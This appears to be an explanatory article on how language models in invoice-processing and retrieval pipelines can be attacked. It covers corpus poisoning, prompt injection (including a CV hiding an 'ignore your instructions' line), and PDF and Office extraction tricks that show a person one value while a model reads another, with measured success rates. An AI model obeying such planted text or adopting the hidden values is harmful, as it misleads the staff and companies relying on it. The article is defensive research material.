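# Language models as attack surface in data-processing and retrieval pipelines

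## What is in such a pipeline, and what is its attack surface?

A language model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns learned from large amounts of text. The best-known ones write replies in a chat window, but companies also run them inside systems that process documents, where, for example, one model turns a scanned page into text and another decides which department gets an email. Much of what these models read is untrusted data, meaning data that someone outside the operator's control could have written or changed. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data into it, get data out of it, or influence what it does, and a language model that reads untrusted data is one of those points.

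Many of these systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes the answer from them. A company can then change what the system can answer by changing the documents, without retraining the model. An outsider can sometimes change the answers in the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can steer the answer through outside content alone, without touching the model or the user's prompt.

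### One invoice through the mailbox

A company might ask its suppliers to email invoices to a single address. Software reads each invoice, passes it to the right queue and drafts an entry in the accounts. It also keeps a searchable copy, and a RAG system lets staff ask what the company last paid for printer toner, or which bank account a supplier uses. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a similar product without the RAG system. It is an agent in the accounting software Business Central that monitors a mailbox, opens a record for every PDF attachment, extracts the invoice data, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to check. Suppose a toner supplier sends the example company an invoice.

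The parser converts the attachment to plain text. Ordinary code can do this when the PDF already contains characters, but a scan needs optical character recognition (OCR), which now usually means a trained model. Microsoft's agent sends its PDFs to an OCR service called Azure Document Intelligence. In both cases, the sender wrote every byte of the input. A parser is an interpreting component, meaning that its behaviour depends on the structure or meaning of the data it receives. The disk that holds the attachment only stores the data, so it is not an interpreting component. A plain PDF library is one, even though it is not a model. It is also a deterministic component, meaning ordinary code that follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input.

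A router then decides which model, tool, queue or person handles the message. It can use fixed rules or a small classifier, which is a language model that outputs only a label such as "invoice" or "complaint". Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes both approaches in the step that identifies the supplier. The agent looks for exact matches on government registration numbers such as VAT numbers and compares names and addresses for similarity. When exact matching fails, an AI-powered search goes through past transactions and the supplier list. The sender types the VAT number and so has some influence over whether that search runs.

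To make the searchable copy, ordinary code cuts the supplier's text into passages, often one or a few paragraphs long. An encoder interprets each passage and computes its embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. The encoder is a language model, although it doesn't generate text. An index then stores the embeddings without interpreting them.

Three weeks later an employee asks which bank account the toner supplier uses. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write out the usual search step in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences. Let q be the question, D the collection of stored texts D₁ to D_N, E the encoder, and σ a similarity score such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Then

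R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

In dense retrieval, the system scores every stored text against the question and keeps the k best. Keyword retrieval replaces the encoder with ordinary code that scores texts by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. In both cases, the employee writes the question and suppliers write much of the text that competes to match it. Many systems add a reranker, a model that takes the question together with each of the first results and reorders them.

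Code must then fit the surviving passages within the generator's maximum input length. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) treats this packing step as a separate, underexplored attack surface. The step doesn't require a model, but a long or favourably placed passage can push legitimate evidence past the cut-off, and each passage may look harmless on its own.

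The generator F produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P). The employee writes q, the operator writes the instruction P, and R(q, D) consists of retrieved passages, including the toner invoice.

Microsoft's agent also acts on what it reads in the mailbox. It works through the pages of Business Central as a human user would, choosing buttons and filling in fields. Captions, tooltips and general instructions guide each step, without a sequence fixed in advance by a programmer. When the software rejects an entry, the agent can process the error message and adjust its input. The agent is limited by its privilege, which is what a component can read, change or send. An administrator sets its permissions, and it needs a person's approval to create a supplier or turn a draft into a purchase invoice.

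One invoice may therefore pass through five language models: a modern OCR model, the classifier, the encoder, the reranker and the generator. Only the generator resembles a chatbot. The classifier returns a label, the reranker a score and the encoder a list of numbers, and some of these models are small enough to run on a laptop. All five belong together for security purposes because each learned its behaviour from examples and a sender can change its output by choosing different words.

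### Measuring the surface

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. This definition is enough to list those points, but it gives no way to compare two designs. Manadhata and Wing (2011) proposed a way to do so in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*. An earlier method, from Microsoft's Michael Howard, had ranked seven versions of Windows by counting features that attackers often used, weighted by expert judgement. When Manadhata and Wing tried that method on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the features or the weights.

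Their own model has three classes of resource:

- Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points).
- Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are persistent things, such as files and database records, through which an attacker and the system can pass data to each other.

An entry point can be indirect. If the parser receives the invoice and passes its text to the encoder, the encoder is also an entry point, as is any later component that receives the text. This recursive part of the definition matters most for the mailbox, because a supplier connects only to the mail server.

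Each resource's weight is its damage potential relative to the effort of using it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, a channel's on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. Effort means only the access rights an attacker must first acquire, not the attacker's skill or computing power. A rough version for the mailbox follows.

| Part of the mailbox | Class | Damage potential | Access the attacker needs |
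|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice address | Channel | Accepts whole files | The address |
| Parser | Direct entry point | Whatever its process can read and write | The address |
| Encoder, reranker | Indirect entry points | Low privilege: they return numbers | The address |
| Generator with drafting tool | Indirect entry point and exit point | Reads all suppliers' records, writes drafts | The address |
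| Stored invoices | Untrusted data items | Files, so they can carry more than text | The address to add one, a staff login to read them |
| Staff question box | Channel | Accepts typed text | A staff login |

The right-hand column shows why Microsoft recommends keeping the monitored mailbox internal and having employees forward invoices to it. The agent picks up whatever reaches that mailbox, so this setup means an attacker needs an employee to pass the message on. The product also blocks every supplier record the agent creates until a person unblocks it. This lowers the damage potential of the drafting step and, like the mailbox restriction, doesn't change a model.

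Manadhata and Wing also prove that if one system has all the entry and exit points, channels and untrusted data items of another, plus at least one more, then it has more potential attacks, everything else being equal. So a mailbox with a reranker has a larger attack surface than the same mailbox without one. It would be a mistake to rely on this result too heavily, though.

 

In the model, a "potential attack" is any sequence of events in which the system receives or sends data, so delivering a legitimate invoice counts as one. The proof is essentially that a new entry point makes new sequences possible.

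Comparing sets also cannot rank two versions when one component replaces another. If the company replaces dense retrieval with keyword retrieval, neither version's attack surface contains the other's, so the company has to add up the weights instead. Manadhata and Wing use the measure only for similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and they warn that a large surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. In the mailbox example, a mail archive and a generator with the same privileges and access rights would score the same, although only the generator might act on a sentence in the invoice. The general framework could include a term for this difference, but the 2011 estimates of damage potential do not.

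### Trust boundaries and kinds of harm

MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program that separates untrusted data from data the program assumes is trustworthy. Validation code should check untrusted data before it crosses the line. A program violates the boundary when it mixes both kinds of data in one structure or message.

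*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026), which catalogues RAG threats from 43 publications, marks two boundaries as essential. Documents cross the first when they enter the system, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the generator's prompt. The company can guard the mail server by checking senders and file types. The prompt is harder to guard because it holds the operator's instructions and the supplier's words in one message. This mixing fits MITRE's description of a violation, but it is also how RAG works. Prompt injection exploits it by placing text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the task its operator set. The mailbox has a further boundary where the generator's output enters the accounts, and Microsoft's design puts a person there.

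Security engineers sort attacks by three kinds of harm, which Xu and colleagues adapt to RAG. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. For example, the employee asks for the toner supplier's bank account and gets the attacker's. An attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected documents, such as a rival supplier's price list. An attack on availability makes the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. Tran and colleagues instead sort attacks by accuracy, privacy and fairness, a scheme with a category for biased answers but none for refusals.

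Availability gets little attention elsewhere too. Of the 41 risks in the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 20 concern integrity, 17 confidentiality and one availability, and three concern more than one of these. The low count for availability probably reflects what researchers choose to publish. Availability might rank higher for an accounts department whose system stops responding at the end of the month.

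### Two maps of the same pipeline

Xu and colleagues divide the RAG pipeline into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and the final response with any remedial steps. They identify four attack surfaces. One is corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters documents in a searchable collection so that chosen queries return them. The others are manipulation of the retrieval step, exploitation of retrieved text once it is in the prompt, and extraction of private documents. Nouyep and colleagues use eleven modules and eight surfaces. Four of the surfaces are present in any text pipeline: documents, queries, retrieval and generation. The other four are knowledge graphs, images and other media, conversation memory, and orchestration by an agent, which only some systems have. They classify extraction under the surface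 where the attack occurs, often retrieval, and record the loss of confidentiality separately.

Both maps show attacks concentrated at the start of the pipeline. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack papers (66%) start before retrieval, and in the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 16 of 38 attacks (42%) enter with the documents. Different counting methods probably explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues count papers and file each under the first point where the attacker acts, so a planted document with a hidden command counts as poisoning, which leaves only one attack paper under exploitation of retrieved text. Nouyep and colleagues count distinct attacks and file indirect prompt injection, which arrives inside content such as a document or email, under generation.

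Only 4 of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed focus mainly on the stored documents and their origin. These proportions are rough because experts chose 132 of 552 eligible works for that survey, and a single person coded the catalogue of Nouyep and colleagues.

For the mailbox, the maps differ most on the parser. Nouyep and colleagues class preprocessing and vector indexing as internal modules with no direct attack surface, which an attacker can reach only through an earlier entry point. Xu and colleagues include, under poisoning, a toolkit that hides payloads in a system's data-loading path. Xu and colleagues' placement suits the mailbox better, since the parser is the first program to interpret a stranger's file. Manadhata and Wing would count the parser as part of the surface even if it were only an indirect entry point.

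Xu and colleagues' scheme has no stage for routers. The closest match in Nouyep and colleagues' scheme is orchestration, a surface they included for later extension. None of the 43 publications they reviewed reported an attack on it, but they searched only for work on RAG, so this is weak evidence that routers are safe.

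## Why is interpreting untrusted data riskier than storing or moving it?

A disk stores every invoice the same way, whatever its bytes mean, but a PDF parser's behaviour depends on what the file contains. One field gives the number of objects to expect and another names a compression method, so whoever writes the file also chooses which parts of the parser run, and on what values. The result is usually a page of text, but some files make the parser behave in ways the programmer never intended. An attacker who finds such behaviour can trigger it by emailing a PDF that causes it.

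### Input that acts like a program

Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, trace much insecure software to this problem. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe an exploit as a program that an attacker writes as crafted input. The program runs on the target's bugs and ordinary features, which together form what they call a "weird machine". In a buffer overflow, for example, the input is longer than the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites nearby values that control what the computer does next.

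LangSec's remedy is to define the valid inputs exactly, as a formal language (a set of permitted strings), and to check each input in full before any other code acts on it. The checking code, called a recogniser, accepts every string in the set and rejects everything else. A recogniser for fixed-length records needs only a fixed number of internal states. Nested data, such as the JSON format that many web services exchange, also needs a stack to track which brackets are still open. Some formats can express any computation, and the validity of an input can then be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. A longer report by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), lists PDF, which the example mailbox accepts, among the undecidable formats, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript.

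Designers should therefore treat computational power as a privilege, because a format that lets the sender express more than the task needs also gives the sender more to build an exploit from.

A parser can refuse whatever it cannot check, including every PDF that contains a script, so undecidability doesn't prove that any particular parser is insecure. Sassaman and colleagues similarly recommend that database developers define the small part of the query language that an application needs and reject the rest. They support the general claim with worked cases rather than counts of bugs in simple and complex formats. They also concede that a system with a correct parser could still be exploitable.

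Moving data can involve some interpretation too. A mail server has to read the address on a message, but it can pass the attachment along without parsing it. Sassaman and colleagues cite Daniel Bernstein, who looked back on ten years of his mail server qmail and recommended avoiding parsing wherever possible.

### What changes with a language model

A language model accepts any text as input. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an output from them. This is why a company can use one on invoices that arrive in hundreds of layouts, but it also leaves the model without a grammar it could use to reject an attacker's paragraph.

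The operator's instructions travel in the same sequence of tokens. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), Liu, Jia and colleagues write the prompt p as

p = s ⊕ x

where s is the instruction, x is the data, and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The model f returns f(p). In the mailbox, s might ask for the supplier's name and the total, and x would be the text of the invoice. An attacker who controls the invoice replaces x with an altered version x̃, so the model computes f(s ⊕ x̃). The prompt injection succeeds if the application then carries out the attacker's task instead of the operator's.

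The formula fits the generator and any classifier that works from a written prompt, but not the encoder, which has no instruction to override.

### Why prompts have no parameterised query

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a search page builds its query by putting the name an employee types inside quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the string ends early and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, and Sassaman and colleagues describe the result as a query that is valid for the database in isolation but invalid for the application around it.

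A parameterised query prevents SQL injection through the supplier's name. The application sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The application supplies the name separately, and the database compares it with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. A name full of SQL commands matches no supplier, so nobody has to recognise it as an attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point to similar fixes for related problems. For instance, processors can mark memory as non-executable, which stops many buffer overflows from running the attacker's code.

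A prompt template has a placeholder for the invoice, as a parameterised query does, but ordinary code fills it in before the model receives anything, so the model processes the template and the invoice as a single sequence. Delimiters around the invoice don't change this, since they are tokens in the same sequence.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, illustrates this difference with a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt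 injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

Developers can still make the attack harder, for instance by training a model to ignore instructions in a marked data section, as StruQ and SecAlign do. In the original evaluations of both defences, the attack success rate, here the share of attempts in which the model performed the injected task, was near zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that when later researchers optimised their attacks against each defence, the rate on one benchmark rose to nearly 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign. On another benchmark, the rates were 80–100% and 46%, respectively.

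Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts, and a malicious supplier, for example, can send a hundred invoices. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model about a year old, Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates in coding tasks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some test cases were evidently much harder to attack than others.

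Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can guarantee safety in an ordinary model. Suppose someone must guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

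P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution to 1 when they don't overlap. A TV of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%. Before the model takes context into account, overlap is certain, because the word "pay" has the same embedding in an instruction as in an invoice. For the later layers, which do take context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. A sceptic could reply that training might make it very small. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

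The theorem also does not apply to designs with an enforced barrier, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a policy program outside the model that authorises its actions. *ASIDE* (2025) moves towards such a barrier by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that "pay" is represented by different numbers in an invoice than in an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. But the later layers still mix the two kinds of token, so ASIDE probably does not provide the barrier that the theorem requires.

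*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) is more optimistic than the NCSC about an eventual architectural fix, but notes that web developers still had to solve access control after they had parameterised queries. Similarly, a model with access to the mailbox would need limits on which records it could read, even if it never obeyed instructions in an invoice.

### The confused deputy

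Security engineers have long called a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone else a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

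The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and its user, and no way to state which one it was using. Hardy favours using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

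A generator that can draft payments is in a similar position. The company gives it access to the accounts, and a supplier provides some of the text that determines how it uses that access. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, unlike the classical flaw, this one has no fix. In Hardy's compiler, separate code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no separate code for acting on the supplier's words. Capabilities could still restrict the generator to one supplier's record, but they couldn't ensure that it used the record as the company intended. David C therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

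### Three ways hostile data can succeed

The SQL comparison concerns data that a system obeys. An attacker can also get what they want without giving any instruction. In the mailbox, hostile data can succeed in three ways:

- **The model obeys it.** A line in an invoice tells the generator to give staff a different bank account, and the generator does so.
- **It shifts a score or label.** An invoice repeats the words staff use when they ask about bank accounts, so the search ranks it above the genuine record.
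- **Software reads it differently from a person.** The approver sees one account number on the page and the parser extracts another.

Defences that stop a model from obeying injected instructions may do little to stop injected text from shifting its scores. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested this on Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. Earlier work had found that injected instructions steered 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues instead added comments, labelled as coming from outsiders, that argued for a wrong answer without giving an instruction or stating any new fact about the case. A comment could suggest a looser reading of the question or give an existing detail more weight. One model wrote the comments, a second rejected any that added facts, and a search kept the ones that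 moved Jev's answer most.

The comments overturned 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%), and a separate check found no added facts or other violations in 65 of the 75. The comparison with 1.8% is somewhat unfair, because the injected instructions had to produce one particular answer, while the comments could produce any wrong answer and the search could query Jev many times. But the results for defences support the same conclusion. Four defences that change the prompt, such as telling the model to disregard outside opinions, blocked only 41–57% of the successful comments. When the attack was adapted to these defences, they reduced its success by 24–38%.

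Wang and colleagues' defence queries the model again without the outside comments and keeps the second answer. It blocked all 75 attacks, but it depends on having a trusted record. In the mailbox, the supplier's invoice is itself the record, so removing it would leave the model with nothing to decide about.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, found a similar gap when models judged whether passages answered a search query. They measured how often a model rated a passage as more relevant than human judges had. For Qwen3-32B, injected English instructions raised this rate from 26% to 54%, and a filter that uses a model to find and remove injections lowered it to 30%. With the same filter, natural-sounding but irrelevant English text still produced a rate of 35%. For GPT-OSS-20B, that text produced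 a rate of 24% against a baseline of 22%, so the size of the problem depends on the model. The filter mostly failed to treat copied query phrases as an attack. A modified filter caught nearly all exact copies but often missed reworded queries.

An attacker can also use factually correct passages to shift the opinion a RAG system expresses, as *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes. Neither fact-checking nor an injection detector would catch these passages, because they contain no errors and no instructions.

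Shifted scores seem to be a smaller problem when the task is close to applying a fixed rule. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that Jev resisted attacks better on rule-based tasks such as routing than on phishing detection, which calls for an overall judgement. This fits the LangSec argument, since a precise rule leaves less for the sender to influence. However, if ordinary code could check the rule, it is unclear why a company would use a model.

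The oldest of these problems is that the same data can be interpreted in different ways, which can happen without a model. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website certificate that listed several names. The cryptography library OpenSSL returned only the first name, while the Firefox browser accepted the certificate for any site. Similarly, a file's extracted text can differ from its visible page. Liu and colleagues mention white letters on a white background, which a person cannot see but a PDF converter extracts. In *Research Report*, Max von Hippel and Evan Miyazono give the example of hidden Unicode characters that led coding assistants to generate malicious code.

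If hidden text contains an instruction, as in the NCSC's CV example, a filter that detects instructions might catch it. But the same filter would miss a hidden false account number. Training the generator to ignore instructions wouldn't help either, because the number reaches it as ordinary invoice data. To catch the false number, the company would have to compare the extracted text with the visible page.

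### Errors that pass between stages

When one component in a pipeline misreads an invoice, a different component often does the damage. The mailbox parser outputs plain text, which usually doesn't record whether a sentence was visible on the page. The classifier may label that text a routine invoice, and later software may treat the label as fact. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for components that accept earlier output without checking it independently.

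Schwarz catalogued 41 patterns of risk, most of them supported by text-only tests of models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models often treated text they had decoded, or intentions they had inferred, as if someone had authorised them. These are older models, and the tests used single chat sessions instead of connected pipelines. The tests show how a model can pass on an error, but not how often that would happen across a whole mailbox.

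*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies a system of four connected agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. It counts attacks that get past the validator's review separately from those that lead to an unauthorised action. An attack can get past the validator without leading to an unauthorised action if a later control, such as an authorisation check, stops it. For the mailbox, a fooled classifier therefore matters much less if the payment software checks the bank account against a record that suppliers cannot change.

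Trust between stages can bring SQL injection back. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe systems in which a model writes a database query and a tool runs it as written. Parameterised queries protect an application that fixes the structure of its queries in advance, but here the model chooses the structure, so an attacker who influences the model can influence the whole query. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend restricting the model's output to a small, predefined part of SQL, which is the LangSec remedy.

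Storing the toner supplier's text can delay its effect, because the disk and the index keep it available to later components. An instruction that has no effect on the classifier in March could still reach the generator in June, when an employee asks about a bank account.

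## What can go wrong when a document is turned into text?

The employee who approves the toner supplier's invoice looks at a page, while the classifier, the encoder and the generator get the text that the parser extracted from the same file. The page and the text can differ even when the parser has no bugs, because common document formats store a page's appearance separately from its text. A difference between what two programs read in the same file is called a parser differential. Here, one program draws the page for a person and the other extracts text for a model.

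### How a PDF separates drawing from text

A PDF page consists of drawing commands. A command that prints text contains numeric character codes, a font and a position. To draw the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and paints the matching shape, called a glyph. To extract text, software converts the same codes into letters, usually with a separate table called ToUnicode. Whoever makes the file controls both the font and the table.

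In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) describe a PDF whose font draws a certain character code as an R, while the ToUnicode table maps that code to an A. Wherever the code occurs, the reader sees an R but the extractor returns an A. If the same mismatch affected digits in an invoice, the approver could see one bank account number while the search index contained another.

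A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page through the ActualText attribute, which exists for accessibility and copying. In another of Liu and Ming's examples, the page shows "SAFE" and the attribute contains "FRAUD". Some extractors return the attribute's text and others ignore it. If a font has no ToUnicode table, extractors fall back on the names of its glyphs and then on the raw codes, but programs differ in how they handle these fallbacks.

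Extraction can also put text in the wrong order. Each piece of text has its own coordinates, so a file can draw the whole left column of a table before the right one. A person reads across the rows, but an extractor that follows the order of the drawing commands separates each label from its value.

These features are part of the PDF format's design and support search and screen readers. The PDF standard predates language models that read documents, and it does not require the extracted text to match the page as drawn.

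### Twenty-five gaps in PDFs

Liu and Ming systematically searched the PDF standard for places where the visible page and the extracted text can differ. They had a language model propose ambiguous fields from a machine-readable version of the standard, generated test files for 532 groups of variations, and ran the files through several PDF programs. The programs extracted different text in 72 groups. After merging groups with the same cause and keeping only those with a stable visible page, Liu and Ming were left with 25 extraction gaps in four families.

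| Family | Gaps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | ToUnicode or ActualText assigns different text to visible characters |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that is, for example, white, transparent, tiny or off the page |
| Reading order | 3 | The file stores visible text in a different order from its layout |
| Font decoding | 8 | Font data is missing or incomplete, and extractors fill in the letters differently |

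They then tested 16 PDF processing stacks, including commercial readers, open-source libraries and converters made for language models. Adobe Acrobat did best but still exposed 9 of the 25 gaps, while the open-source library Pdfium exposed 22. Converters made for language models were not reliably safer, with LlamaParse exposing 10 gaps and Docling 18.

Liu and Ming tested whether these gaps affected models' answers by building them into short, realistic documents and sending the documents to seven commercial services in March 2026. Some prompts asked for a summary and others for a specific detail. All seven services were vulnerable, with the number of exploitable gaps ranging from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A gap counted if the attack worked at least once in ten attempts, but in 161 of the 169 successful gap-service pairs, the attack worked at least eight times. When they removed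 the gap and kept the visible text, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's answer.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the results depended more on the ingestion software, which turns an uploaded file into the model's input, than on the model itself. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability but exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's developer interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Gemini 3 exposed 12 through the developer interface and none in its web chat when the PDFs were one page long. Models run locally had the same problem. The desktop applications Ollama and LM Studio passed on misleading text for 16 and 17 gaps, respectively.

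The company with the invoice mailbox therefore cannot judge its exposure from the name of its model and would have to run test files through its own pipeline. Test files can also reveal which parser a system uses, since a four-page PDF gave a different result in each of the 16 stacks. An attacker could identify the company's parser this way if the mailbox sent automatic replies that quoted the invoice.

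### Office files and the $1,000 cell

Modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of XML files, a text format that labels each piece of data. A text extractor has to choose which pieces to read, whether to apply the rules for displaying them, and what order to put them in. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compares these choices in ten widely used extractors with what Office applications display by default.

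Li put unique marker words in the places where a file can hold text and checked which ones each extractor returned. In 31 of these places, at least one extractor's output differed from what the file normally displays. In 19 of them, extractors returned text that a person wouldn't see, such as hidden rows and speaker notes, and in the other 12 they dropped visible text, such as footers and text boxes. PowerPoint extractors mostly exposed hidden text, and Word extractors mostly lost visible text.

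Some extractors return a value in a different form from the one displayed. In Li's main example, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000, and its number format ends with a comma. The comma makes Excel divide the number by a thousand for display, which is a common way to show figures in thousands. Excel displays $1,000, but six of the seven extractors that handle spreadsheets returned 1,000,000. Only Apache Tika returned $1,000.

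In the mailbox, the approver would open the spreadsheet, see a bill for $1,000 and pass it on. The parser would pass 1,000,000 to the generator, which could draft an entry for a thousand times the visible amount. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch the error if the line items used the same format. Li gave the extracted text to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and all three reported 1,000,000 in all ten trials. Claude Opus 5.5 also compared the total with the line items and concluded that it was correct.

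If the approver also checks the draft entry, as Microsoft's agent requires before it creates a purchase invoice, they will probably notice the extra zeros. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. This applies to the employee who asks the RAG system what the company last paid for toner, because they see only the answer.

Li built five attacks of this kind and tried each ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. An attack succeeded if the system adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

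| Attack | What a person sees | What the extractor returns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden injection | A report that mentions no security certification | The report plus a false claim of certification | 65% |
| Silent omission | A pump manual with a limit of 80 psi in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Reordering | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
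| Word joining | "authorized" | "unauthorized", because of a hidden "un" | 61% |

Every system was vulnerable to at least one attack, and all five attacks worked on Gemini's chat assistant in every trial. The overall success rate was 64%, but Li ran repeated trials on a small number of files, so this isn't an estimate of how often such attacks would work on documents in general.

As with PDFs, how the file reached the model made a large difference. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. They misled Google's Gemini in 100% and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. These comparisons are imperfect, since Li asked the chat assistants only to summarise each file but gave the agents prompts written for each document. The agents' tool logs are still evidence that the way the file was read mattered. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked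 the files and inspected the parts, and Antigravity sometimes reported that the cell displayed 1,000 and stored 1,000,000. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which relied on standard extraction, failed in more than 80% of trials.

The company couldn't simply reject files with these features. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word files, and number formats that materially changed a value in 7% of spreadsheets.

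### Why injection detectors miss these attacks

Li's attacks and the test documents from Liu and Ming contain only ordinary claims, names and values, not instructions. A prompt injection detector would miss them, just as it would miss a hidden false account number.

Text extraction also makes hidden instructions harder to detect, because it discards the evidence that a person couldn't see them. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs and put a hidden instruction in a third of them. Given the extracted text, Meta's PromptGuard detector found only 25% of the instructions in the test set. A detector that also used the file's structure, such as text size and position, found 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

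That result probably overstates how well the detector would work on real mail, because the same software generated the training and test files, and all of them were one page long. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left one type of attack, messages hidden as acrostics, out of the training data, the detector scored the infected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

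*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) takes a more general approach and compares the extracted text with the page. The tool searches for text that resembles a known injection, then renders the small area of the page where that text should appear, runs OCR on it, and reports any words that the OCR didn't find. This works for many ways of hiding text. PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and research papers, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers.

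A false account number would get past PhantomLint's first step because it doesn't resemble an instruction. Dropping that step and checking all text would catch some more attacks. But the tool looks for extracted words that are missing from the page and ignores their order, so it would still miss both the reversed contract clause and the lost footer. False alarms would probably be much more common too, since OCR errors caused all three in Murray's test. The tool already takes an average of 68 seconds per conference paper.

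Liu and Ming's own scanner is much faster, taking under 0.3 seconds per academic paper. It looks for structures in the file that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as ActualText or invisible text, but doesn't compare the two. It flagged the fonts in about 7% of academic PDFs, and all 30 cases that Liu and Ming inspected were harmless, mostly by-products of the typesetting system TeX. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer check rather than to block files automatically.

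### Reading the page as an image

A system can avoid text extraction by rendering each page as an image and giving it to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model then receives the same page the approver sees, so a false ToUnicode table has no effect. This is probably why Gemini's web chat exposed none of the 25 gaps in PDFs of up to 80 pages.

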